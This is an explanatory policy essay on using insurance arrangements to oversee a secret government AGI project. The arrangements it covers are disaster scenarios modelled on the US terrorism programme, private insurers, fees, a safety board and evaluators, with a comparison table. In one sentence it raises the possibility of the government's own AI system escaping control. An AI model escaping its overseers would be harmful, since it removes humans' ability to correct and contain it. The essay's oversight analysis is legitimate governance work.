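The American government already makes insurers estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme to share the cost of terrorism with insurers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying part of that programme for AI.

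Every year the Treasury's insurance office describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate their losses and how much the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia, and a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. A contractor combines the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses came to more than $240 billion.

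All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and more than 700 did so that year. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, runs similar exercises, but only 57 firms joined in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, so an AI version could be very cheap.

Part of the benefit comes from writing the scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts have not imagined many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, because people tend to expect the future to resemble the past. Officials who describe a disaster in detail may notice a way to prevent it, even if they estimate its cost poorly. Carpenter and colleagues think the exercise would also calm exaggerated fears, since underwriters would have to work out what each scenario would cost.

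One advantage of this arrangement for a secret project is that insurers would not need security clearances. They could estimate the cost of a week-long power outage without knowing anything about the AI system that caused it.

But in this exercise insurers estimate only how much an attack would cost, and a premium also depends on how likely the attack is. Nor can the totals be used to tell whether one laboratory is more careful than another. Carpenter and colleagues value underwriters partly because underwriters have their own money at stake. Insurers have money at stake in terrorism because the programme requires certain insurers to cover it. Many insurers are now excluding AI, however, and an insurer that has excluded AI disasters loses nothing if its estimate is wrong.

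The evidence from terrorism insurance is encouraging but limited. Carpenter and colleagues cite reports by the Congressional Research Service and the Treasury that the market became stronger under the programme. The government's promise to share large losses probably helped much more than the yearly exercise, which began only in 2016. Trout adds that insurers pay nothing in advance for this promise and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard among them.

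Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be global or set off other catastrophes, and so might not fit into a single scenario. The choice of scenario could also become political. If the government ran the AGI project, the Treasury might rather ask about a foreign hacker than about the government's own system escaping.

### How the six compare

| Arrangement | Money at stake | Access to secret work | Effect on price | Power to stop work | Independence from the operator | Independence from the government |
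|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private first layer | Up to the policy limit | Only with clearances | Direct, unless the contract reimburses it | Only if the law requires cover | Good, except for a captive | Good, but needs clearances |
| Developers' mutual | Members' own capital | Unlikely for competitors | Direct, unless the contract reimburses it | Only if the law requires membership | Weak with one member | Good |
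| Risk-based fee | None for those who set it | Possible for some experts | Direct, unless the contract reimburses it | None | Good if most experts are outsiders | Weak |
| Safety board | None | A legal right, which officials may resist | None | Only if Congress grants it | Good | Partial |
| Independent evaluators | Reputation only | By permission | Only if a payer uses their findings | None | Weak if the operator hires them | Good unless the government hires them |
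| Disaster scenarios | Little while insurers exclude AI | Not needed | Indirect | None | Good | Weak, since officials choose the scenarios |

*Ratings are for a secret project with one contractor and assume no special safeguards beyond those listed.*

### Combinations that cover each other's gaps

An insurer has money at stake but may not understand the technology. Weil suggests that it hire an evaluator that does. An evaluator such as METR loses no money by being wrong, but it would then work for a client that wanted bad news early, and the insurer could read evidence too sensitive to publish. With $500 million at stake and $40 million a year in premiums, an insurer could afford a thorough evaluation. Both would still need clearances, so the government could shut them out at the same time.

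A safety board could help the insurer, because the board would have a legal right to enter the project and could tell Congress if the government kept the insurer out. In return, the insurer could act on board warnings that officials ignored, by raising the premium or declining to renew. The law would have to allow the board to share secret findings with the insurer.

Disaster scenarios could also help set the risk-based fee. Insurers would estimate how much harm a disaster would do, Trout's survey would estimate how likely it was, and the fee would be the product of the two. The fee-setting agency would not have to guess the damage by itself, and the contractor would have a financial reason to care about the scenarios. But the government would control both the scenarios and the fee, so it would be wise to let the safety board choose some of the scenarios and publish a summary of the survey.

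A private insurer would charge a premium to cover the first $500 million of any loss, and would inspect the laboratory. An official fee would cover everything above that, including disasters that would bankrupt the insurer. If the premium rose sharply while the fee stayed the same, Congress would have a reason to ask whether someone had pressed for a low estimate when the fee was set. The contract would need a fixed allowance for both payments.

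Pairing evaluators with disaster scenarios would achieve less. Both produce information, but neither costs the contractor anything, and officials could read the reports and change nothing.

Even all six together could not stop the work unless Congress wrote that power into law. A large commercial reactor cannot legally run without insurance, and Congress could make a similar rule for the AGI system. If the private layer of insurance lapsed, the contractor would have to pause training until it found another insurer or the safety board publicly agreed that it could continue.

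Such a rule would give a private company a lot of influence over a national project. An insurer might leave because of losses elsewhere, as many did after September 2001, even if the project had become no more dangerous. The board could deal with this by finding out why the insurer had left. It would be harder to deal with a government that believes a rival is about to build AGI first. That government could ask Congress to repeal the rule, but it would have to do so openly, and the insurer's reasons for leaving would be part of the debate.
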